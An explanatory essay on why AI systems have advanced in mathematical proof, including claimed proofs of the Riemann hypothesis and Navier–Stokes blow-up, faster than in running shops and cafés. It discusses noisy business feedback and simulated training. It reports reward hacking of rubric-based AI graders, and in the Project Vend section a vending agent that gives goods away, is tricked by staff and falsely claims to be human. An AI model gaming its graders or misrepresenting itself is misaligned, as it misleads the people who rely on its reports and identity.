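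Both halves of the illustration are exaggerated. Attempts at a proof aren't independent, because they come from the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. The 1% might be an average over ten theorems, with a 10% chance per attempt on one of them and no chance on the other nine. After 500 attempts at each, the model will almost certainly have proved that theorem and none of the others. The chance of success on a theorem picked at random from the ten is then about 10%, rather than 99.3%.

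A manager can mark down surplus salad, correct a price the next morning or ask someone to swap shifts, but the shop half is calculated as if a single mistake ruins everything. If the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1% per decision, and the chance of making none in 500 decisions rises to about 61%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is about 95%.

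Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as poisoning a customer or running out of cash. The agent can repair others only if it notices them, and an empty shelf is easier to notice than the loss of a regular customer. Mistakes also cluster. For example, an agent that wrongly believes demand is falling will order too little every day until it corrects that belief. For the same average error rate, clustering raises the chance of a faultless run above 0.7%, but it also makes the bad runs worse.

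### How long it takes to see that a policy works

A second illustration, also with invented numbers, concerns the delay and noise in the shop's accounts. Suppose the quarterly profits of similar shops have a standard deviation of $10,000, which means that results typically differ from the average by about that much. A better ordering policy adds $2,000 a quarter. The owner wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The standard formula for the number of results needed under each policy is:

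n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10,000 ÷ 2,000)² ≈ 392

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Each result is one shop's profit for one quarter, so the comparison requires about 392 shop-quarters under the old policy and another 392 under the new one. A single shop would need about 98 years under each policy to produce that many results.

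A proof needs only one check. If each check took five minutes, one computer could check about 26,000 proofs in the 90 days the owner waits for a single noisy figure.

A chain can make this comparison much more easily than a lone café. With 784 similar restaurants, 392 per policy, it could finish in one quarter. If it also adjusted for each restaurant's past profits, and those predicted 64% of the variation in the next quarter's results, about 141 restaurants per policy would be enough. By this argument, a McDonald's should again be one of the easier restaurants for AI to learn to run, provided the chain is willing to experiment on it. But this experiment would compare only two policies, and reinforcement learning needs to score a great many attempts.

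An AI could learn from waste, late deliveries and gaps on shelves, which are visible every day, without waiting for the quarterly accounts. But daily measures can mislead. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, describe SMB Bench, a simulation of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. When they optimised daily scores for restocking single items, the scores rose and the 90-day profit fell. Delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash connect one day's orders with the next, and a score for a single item doesn't measure those effects. Sales records also leave out customers who wanted something that had sold out, so an agent that orders too little sees low sales and may conclude that demand is low.

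### Missing records and knowledge picked up on the job

Ease of checking can't fully explain the order. Anyone can see at a glance whether a shirt is folded, yet Patel (2025) points out in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that robotics developers are collecting data in a thousand homes to teach machines to fold laundry. People need very little training to do useful work with the same robots by remote control. Attempts have to be easy to make as well as easy to check, and needing few of them helps a great deal.

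Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had raised a related problem that June in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Language models learned from vast amounts of internet text, but there is no comparable record of people using computers to complete tasks. Long tasks also produce little feedback for the effort, since a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Managerial decisions probably leave even poorer records. A shop's files may show that the manager ordered 40 crates on Tuesday, but they seldom show why or what would have happened with 30.

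Bansal and colleagues trained a model to imitate 65,235 recorded actions from 44 profitable runs by leading AI models, then let it take over the simulated wholesaler on day 60. In 17 of 24 trials it broke down early because of badly formed commands or excessive output, and it never beat the original run's profit. They think a plausible cause is that the records left out the leading models' private reasoning. These trials don't prove that training on human records would fail in the same way, but those records have a similar gap.

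Much of what a manager knows never gets into the files. Patel's example in the December essay is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the small tasks change from day to day. Building a training programme for every such task isn't worthwhile, whereas a person picks them up in passing. Shop managers need plenty of similar knowledge, such as which supplier's tomatoes arrive bruised.

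Patel therefore considers weak learning on the job the main obstacle. In the June essay, he compares using language models to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student has to play from those notes, which would never be good enough. Patel found that models picked up his preferences during a writing session but lost them when it ended. Summaries of earlier work helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

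Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that people mostly learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same for AI. Greenblatt thinks AI is worse at this because it judges its own success less reliably and learns less from each example, but considers these differences of degree and thinks AI is improving at both. If Greenblatt is right, AI has trouble learning on the job partly because it has trouble checking its work. An agent that can't tell whether yesterday's order was a mistake can't learn from it.

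Later results show some learning within a single run. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its own model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, gradually bargained down prices over repeated orders in a simulated year of online trading. The suppliers followed fixed negotiating rules, which makes them easier to learn than people. In one run of SMB Bench, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at first arranged emergency purchases to protect deliveries to only two of its six restaurant and catering customers. On day 10, it identified that those two had kept up their orders while the other four had roughly halved theirs, and it protected deliveries to all six that morning.

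Bansal and colleagues examined 323 simulated quarters, run by nine leading models, in which missed deliveries made customers order less. In 69 of them, the model wrote down that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in orders, but in only 12 of those did it also protect all six customers within three mornings. In the other 57, the model had found the right explanation but didn't act on it promptly, so checking wasn't the obstacle there.

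Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, adds that intelligence doesn't replace experience. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compares a new superintelligent system to the most gifted university graduate. It would be a great entry-level employee in any profession, but Apple would be unwise to make it chief executive, because it wouldn't know the company's culture or have the relationships and trust that people build over years. Running more copies of the system wouldn't remove the need for experience, because some lessons depend on events that haven't happened yet.

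Ord estimates that the resulting delay could be anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This is a guess, and many copies of an AI could shorten the delay by pooling their experience. A shop manager's job is presumably near the lower end of the range, since a shop goes through its busy and slow seasons within a year and many people learn to run one. Ord's argument is much stronger for the head of a large company than for the manager of a McDonald's.

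### Grading work that has no formal check

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. This counts against part of Hilton's argument. A commenter on Hilton's essay guessed that training hadn't relied on translation into formal language, and that AI had become better at judging informal proofs. Human mathematicians have also improved mostly without formal checking. If AI judges can keep up with the AI that writes the proofs, translation may be unnecessary, and training with AI judges might also work for other tasks that can't be formally checked.

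Hilton agreed that formal translation hadn't driven these results, but guessed that training still depended on known answers or reference solutions. Those run out once a model goes beyond what people have solved. Hilton also thought machine learning was less robust than human judgement, but was not confident about any of this.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters a great deal when a model makes many attempts. In the illustration above, 500 attempts contain about five correct proofs and 495 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 1% of the wrong proofs will pass about five of them along with the correct ones, so about half of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Training makes this worse if it rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts.

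Developers increasingly use rubrics to score work that has no formal check. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "names the most dangerous side effect", written for a particular question. A second AI model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is those criteria's share of the total weight. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics have extended reinforcement learning to open-ended questions that have no checkable answer.

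Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such scores remain during training. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had a panel of three leading models mark the same answers. Among the criteria that the grader newly credited as met, they measured the share that all three panel models judged unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

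Using the strong grader did not solve the problem, though. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance may explain the result but haven't tested that by changing the rubrics. The models they trained were small, and AI judges rather than doctors or scientists made the final comparisons.

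Someone writing a rubric for shop management would face the same difficulty. It is easy to list what a good manager does, such as checking the stock and answering suppliers, and hard to list every way of losing money while doing all of it. There are two further problems:

- Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. They got better results by rewriting the question as a specific scenario and designing the rubric with it. This could help an agent practise single decisions, such as what to order after a supplier cancels, but those don't add up to a year in charge.
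- AI judges lose accuracy sharply as the work they judge gets longer, according to a benchmark that *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites. Three months of decisions in a shop make a very long piece of work.

### Practising in simulated businesses

Developers could instead simulate businesses to provide the quick, easy feedback that management lacks. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which models would learn pricing and stock control through reinforcement learning. A simulation can cover a business quarter in less than three months, and developers can restart it from any day.

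Bansal and colleagues used SMB Bench in this way to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights are public. They picked a morning from a leading model's earlier run, restored the business to its exact state that morning, and had Qwen run it to the end of the quarter four times. Each continuation had the same past and the same chance events, so differences in profit came from the decisions. Keeping these the same removes much of the noise that makes a real shop slow to learn from. Qwen earned a reward of 1 if it finished the quarter with more profit than the earlier run, and 0 otherwise.

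They then compared the trained and untrained versions on a business that neither had seen, with identical instructions, for 12 quarters each. Both lost money. The trained version lost an average of $4,495 a quarter and the untrained one $5,984, but the difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The test could reliably detect only differences of about $2,300 or more. By the formula used for the shop, detecting a difference of $1,489 would take roughly 55 quarters for each version. Simulating those quarters would be faster than waiting for real ones, but the results would still cover only one business.

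Training changed the model's behaviour more clearly than its profit. The untrained version withdrew its protection for customers 5.8 times a quarter, and the trained version did so once. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one. Both versions identified about equally often that empty shelves hide demand, so training seems to have made the model more consistent without improving its diagnosis. The trained version kept too little stock, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases to honour its commitments consistently. The experiment was small, with only four rounds of training, and researchers had themselves worked out some of the rules in the instructions.

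A better simulation would not solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide how its customers and suppliers behave. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that real markets have hidden, changing conditions and no single correct course of action, while simplified markets are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business hard. An agent may learn a simulation's rules very well and then have to deal with suppliers who don't follow them.

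### Does skill at checkable tasks spread?

If mathematical training also made models better managers, slow feedback in shops would matter less. Hilton thinks some transfer is likely enough to take seriously and may already have happened in models trained to reason. But mathematical skill seems to help people only to a limited extent in other work, and machine learning systems generally transfer what they learn less well than people do. The deeper a system goes into specialised mathematics, the more it will depend on intuitions that are useless elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the broader claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

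Programming is the field most likely to benefit from AI's skill at mathematics. One commenter pointed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches certain proofs with programs, and argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. That is plausible for writing a program to an exact specification. But much of a programmer's work is finding out what the customer wants, and feedback on that is slow and vague.

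*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites one study in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions graded by rubric gave better results than training on either alone. Because the mixture included open-ended questions, the study doesn't show that training on mathematics alone improves judgement. Companies may also change tasks instead of waiting for AI's skill to spread to them. Hilton expects the economy to adapt many tasks to suit AI, though perhaps more slowly than AI improves.

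### Choosing what to prove

The argument from checking applies to proofs, but not to choosing questions and building theories, the top step of the scale for mathematics. A commenter on Hilton's essay thought that a choice of what to prove is much harder to verify than a proof. Ord said in July 2026 that AI hadn't shown any ability to invent theories, but that it might come soon.

Theory building fits most of Wei's conditions poorly. Mathematicians may disagree about whether a new theory is any good, and finding out can take years. They can't test thousands of theories at once, and whether one catches on depends partly on fashion and on who happens to read it. By contrast, a policy for ordering stock produces a profit or a loss every quarter, and a chain can test it in hundreds of restaurants. If ease of checking determines the order, AI should prove hard theorems before it runs a shop well,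 but it may learn to order stock and set prices before it can invent a theory worth a Fields Medal.

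## How far has AI got in mathematics?

By early December 2026, AI systems had helped prove some of the hardest theorems mathematicians had ever attempted, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in the field. These results reach the top of the third step on the scale for mathematics, which is proving a result that somebody has already stated. It's much less clear whether AI has reached the next two steps, writing a publishable paper unaided and building theory.

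### Contests and problems with known answers

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, all but Problem 6, and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Some months later, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had reached gold-medal level.

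Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's FrontierMath collection, is closer to research. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The model then solved the last problem in the set that no AI had yet solved.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong reference answers lower scores because correct solutions are marked as mistakes. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58%, so the correction explains only part of the rise. A bigger limitation is that a model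 can sometimes find the right number without being able to prove it.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of n dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid of n dots spaced one unit apart gives almost 2n pairs of dots at that distance, since each dot away from the edges has four partners and each pair uses two dots. A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of a unit apart, a dot's partners are five spacings away. Four lie along its row or column, and another eight lie three spacings in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 partners, or almost 6n pairs in a large grid. With a spacing of 1/√325, each dot has 24 partners, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15².

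Larger grids allow more partners per dot, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed the problem in 1946, conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. For every positive δ, however small, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to find ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ. The difference could be too small to notice on a real sheet of paper. If δ were 0.01, the number of dots would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ for the number of partners per dot to rise tenfold.

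The grid works because of arithmetic. Counting a dot's partners means counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. Mathematicians count these ways by treating each dot as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies many richer number systems of this kind, and the model used them to build its counterexample.

Specialists in discrete geometry had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, because the grid looked as good as possible. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but had no particular reason to look. Even so, mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for the top journals, as Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reported.

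### How often does AI solve an open problem?

In 2025, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and selection, on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them, but only slightly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematicians chose the problems and gradually learned how to word their prompts. Encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though they don't know why.

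Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra. They included new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space, and the first proof that there are non-sofic groups (algebraic structures that rearrangements of finite sets can't approximate). People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, at OpenAI's public prices for an earlier model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

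Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set is more informative about failures, because Epoch fixed the list in advance. It contains 68 open problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. OpenAI's ten successes cost about $200 each on average, within that limit. Either the Erdős problems are much harder for AI, or OpenAI's ten came from a longer list that included many failures, or both. AI is therefore some way from solving open problems reliably on a small budget, even though some of its first successes have been cheap.

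### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids such as air and water move. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

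On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and a Lean proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms and becomes thinner and faster without limit, while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force, so the theorem settles it. But mathematicians had also spent decades trying to find out whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and this proof doesn't answer that question.

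About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked on the problem at the same time. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. That is at least 20,000 times what Epoch allowed for an Erdős problem.

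People made many of the strategic decisions. OpenAI's researchers began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others to prove that it can blow up. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. By OpenAI's account, the researchers supplied none of the key mathematics, but they did much of what the head of a large research team does.

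There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from, which affects how much credit the agents deserve but not whether the theorem is true. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already nearing a solution with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. They were following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster told NPR he believes that OpenAI learned of their approach. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

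Mathematicians generally accept the theorem because the Lean code compiles. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the code with the paper presenting the theorem and found that the two don't match. For one estimate, the paper claims that controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires five. For another estimate, the Lean code has a different formula, derived by a different argument.

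A school-level example illustrates the cause. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked to write the argument in Lean. The model instead wrote a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was wrong.

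Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code gives no assurance that OpenAI's paper is free of errors, though they don't claim that it contains any. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Until someone checks the paper itself, other mathematicians can safely use the theorem but not the intermediate results.

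### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the size of these errors to the zeta function, which takes one point on a plane and returns another. The function returns zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other points where it returns zero lie on the vertical line whose first coordinate is ½. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that if the hypothesis is true, the errors are as small as they can be. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of these points, but there are infinitely many.

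On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had worked on it for about six weeks with an internal version of Claude. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". He wrote in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026).

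Nobody can read 17 million lines, so the people checking them had to rule out more than ordinary mistakes. The code might have proved a subtly different theorem or exploited a fault in Lean itself. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both possibilities within a day:

- They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
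- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted that export. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version with only about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results from independent checks. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, had told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was right.

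Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has outlined the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech article on the shortened proof. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Whole numbers show why this is useful: a nonzero multiple of a million can't be smaller than a million. Rubinstein's fuller account, written with help from three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Others have produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with a lot of help from AI, but no independent person has reviewed either in full.

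The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would have made a mathematician under 40 an obvious candidate for the Fields Medal, so the result meets the standard for elite mathematics if Claude deserves enough of the credit. Alpöge's own description suggests that Claude did the harder part, but a professional mathematician chose the direction, and nobody has reported the same success without a professional mathematician involved.

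The result also partly answers the suspicion that AI solves only famous problems that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Success on a problem that people picked beforehand is much harder to dismiss. But this is still only one problem, and solving it doesn't tell us what share of other hard problems AI can solve.

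### Which results have people checked?

OpenAI has announced more results than mathematicians can easily absorb. In October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). One of the manuscripts concerned a region where the zeta function has no zeros. About six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded that result by showing that there are no zeros anywhere to the right of the critical line.

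On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number. The conjecture concerns how little space an infinitely thin needle needs to turn round. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics, which relates to another Millennium problem. OpenAI has withheld this proof while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it.

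Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a blow-up for Navier–Stokes without an outside force, in a 79-page paper released on the same day as the Riemann proof. The claim depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released by late November.

| Kind of check | Results | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have run the computer check | Riemann hypothesis; Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A full explanation of the first; a human check of the paper on the second |
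| The developer supplies a Lean proof | The ten results of August; many of the 722 manuscripts | Confirmation, paper by paper, that the Lean theorem and the written argument match |
| Mathematicians accept the result | Unit distance disproof | Nothing major |
| The proof is public, but experts are still studying it | Kakeya conjecture; Exponential Time Hypothesis; the rest of the 722 manuscripts | Independent confirmation |
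| Outsiders can't yet check it fully | Yang–Mills; Navier–Stokes without an outside force | The proof itself in the first case, the numerical certificate in the second |

Counting manuscripts is therefore a bad way to measure progress. Over two months, before the recent breakthroughs, Litt found 12 or 13 new papers on a preprint site that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style convinced him that language models had written them. He used to spot such papers in ten seconds, but by then he needed several minutes, because the introductions had become reasonable and even interesting. OpenAI's manuscripts come from a far stronger model, so a smaller share of them is probably nonsense. But if errors are rarer and better hidden, experts need more time to find each one.

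### Uneven ability within mathematics

In the same interview, Litt described AI's skill as very uneven. Models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could experiment by writing code and where training data is probably plentiful. In algebraic geometry and number theory they were "just not that good". They tended to look for the statement, or something close to it, in the literature and then add one or two steps of reasoning. A graduate student with the same knowledge would have got much further. Litt also saw little variety among the models, which mostly solved the same problems, whereas human mathematicians think in many different ways.

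AI may still be uneven across mathematics, but Litt's examples of weak fields are out of date. The unit distance disproof relied on algebraic number theory, and the Riemann hypothesis is the central problem of number theory.

Litt thought the main obstacle was a general one, that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. He expected high-quality mathematical research to arrive at about the same time as software projects of that length. On this view, mathematics and management are difficult for the same reason. Later results make that less convincing, though they don't refute it. Thousands of agents working in parallel found the Navier–Stokes proof in under four days, with researchers passing ideas between them, and Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks. Neither case shows an agent keeping a project on course for months by itself. But both suggest that people can split up a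 very long mathematical task or shorten it with enough computing power, whereas a shop manager can't get through a year of trading faster by hiring more assistants.

### Exposition, choice of questions and theory

Schneier on Security divides AI's mathematical successes up to August 2026 into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The best example disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Finding the counterexample meant searching a great many possibilities, but checking it was quick. Other successes apply known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought of using them. None required extensive new theory. The essay concludes that AI is very good at searching and recombining ideas, but weak at building "deep and sustained new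 theory".

The essay appeared before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and it is too early to say whether they are exceptions. Rubinstein's outline connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. That sounds more like recombination, although an unexpected connection between old subjects can grow into a new theory. To judge whether this one will, mathematicians have to understand the proof and then see whether its ideas help with other problems. In an early sign that they might, Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to zeta functions of other number systems. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but the result depends on three outside theorems that nobody had yet compared with the originals.

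Exposition is a more obvious weakness. Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, said OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans". It doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Buckmaster called it terribly written, but admitted that his own AI-assisted paper, rushed out in response, wasn't well written either. Of Tao's five stages of a solution, such papers complete proof and verification but barely begin explanation. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

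The proof may be hard to read partly because readability wasn't a priority. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote on X that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway and had let the proof grow because he found big numbers funny. He also apologised for claiming, as a joke, that the written proof was over 250,000 pages long. Five days after the announcement, Sernau's group and Claude had removed more than 99% of the code and written a separate, more readable version of about 300,000 lines. AI can evidently shorten a proof very quickly when asked. It remains uncertain whether it can explain a proof well enough for specialists to learn from, because nobody has fully reviewed the long accounts it helped write.

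AI also didn't choose any of the famous questions. Riemann posed his in 1859, Erdős posed his in 1946, and the Clay Institute selected Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills in 2000. Mathematicians had already decided that the answers would matter. AI systems did choose many intermediate questions, and Claude's contributions to the Riemann proof must have included some good choices. But deciding what would help with a given theorem is easier than deciding which theorem is worth years of other people's attention, and AI hasn't clearly chosen such a theorem yet.

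Jacob Tsimerman, one of the four Fields medallists of 2026, told Quanta Magazine in July that AI would be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years, and that he thinks the future of the field is in jeopardy. He has stopped taking graduate students, because someone who begins a conventional project now may be preparing for a career that won't exist. He isn't a neutral observer, since he announced on the day he received the medal that he was joining OpenAI. But he had expressed similar worries publicly in May, and the proofs of Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis have since made them look more reasonable.

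Tsimerman's case is strongest for solving problems, which is what he most enjoys, but he has also developed a framework that other mathematicians use. In 2018, while proving a conjecture in geometry, he and two colleagues developed o-minimal GAGA, which offered a new way to find hidden algebraic structure and led to new results for years. AI can now prove theorems at the level that wins Fields Medals, at least with skilled people guiding it, but mathematicians have not yet adopted a framework like that from an AI.

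## What happened when AI agents ran real shops and cafés?

AI agents have been much less successful at running ordinary businesses than at proving theorems. Since the spring of 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put language models in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café, with real money and customers. The vending machines eventually made a profit, but the shop and the café had not as of the latest reports, from September and November 2026.

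The table shows how the agents and the people divided the work. People did all of the physical part.

| Trial | Models | What the agent controlled | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stock, prices, messages to customers and suppliers | Screened its emails, filled the machine |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The same, with better records and a web browser | Approved purchases, delivered goods, undid bad deals |
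| Newsroom machine (2025) | The set-ups from both phases | Stock and prices | Tried to trick it |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (from April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, Claude Fable 5 by July | Bank account, bookkeeping, ordering, prices, rotas, cameras | Served customers, stepped in on labour law |
| Andon Café, Stockholm (from April 2026) | Google's Gemini, reportedly 3.1 Pro | Menu, suppliers, hiring, stock, basic accounts | Made the coffee, dealt with digital identity checks |

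### Project Vend

In the first trial, Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small vending machine in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web, set prices, email suppliers and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Claudius wasn't told that people reviewed its emails before they went out.

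Claudius lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted metal objects too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, and the steepest fall in its net worth came from buying many of them and selling them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

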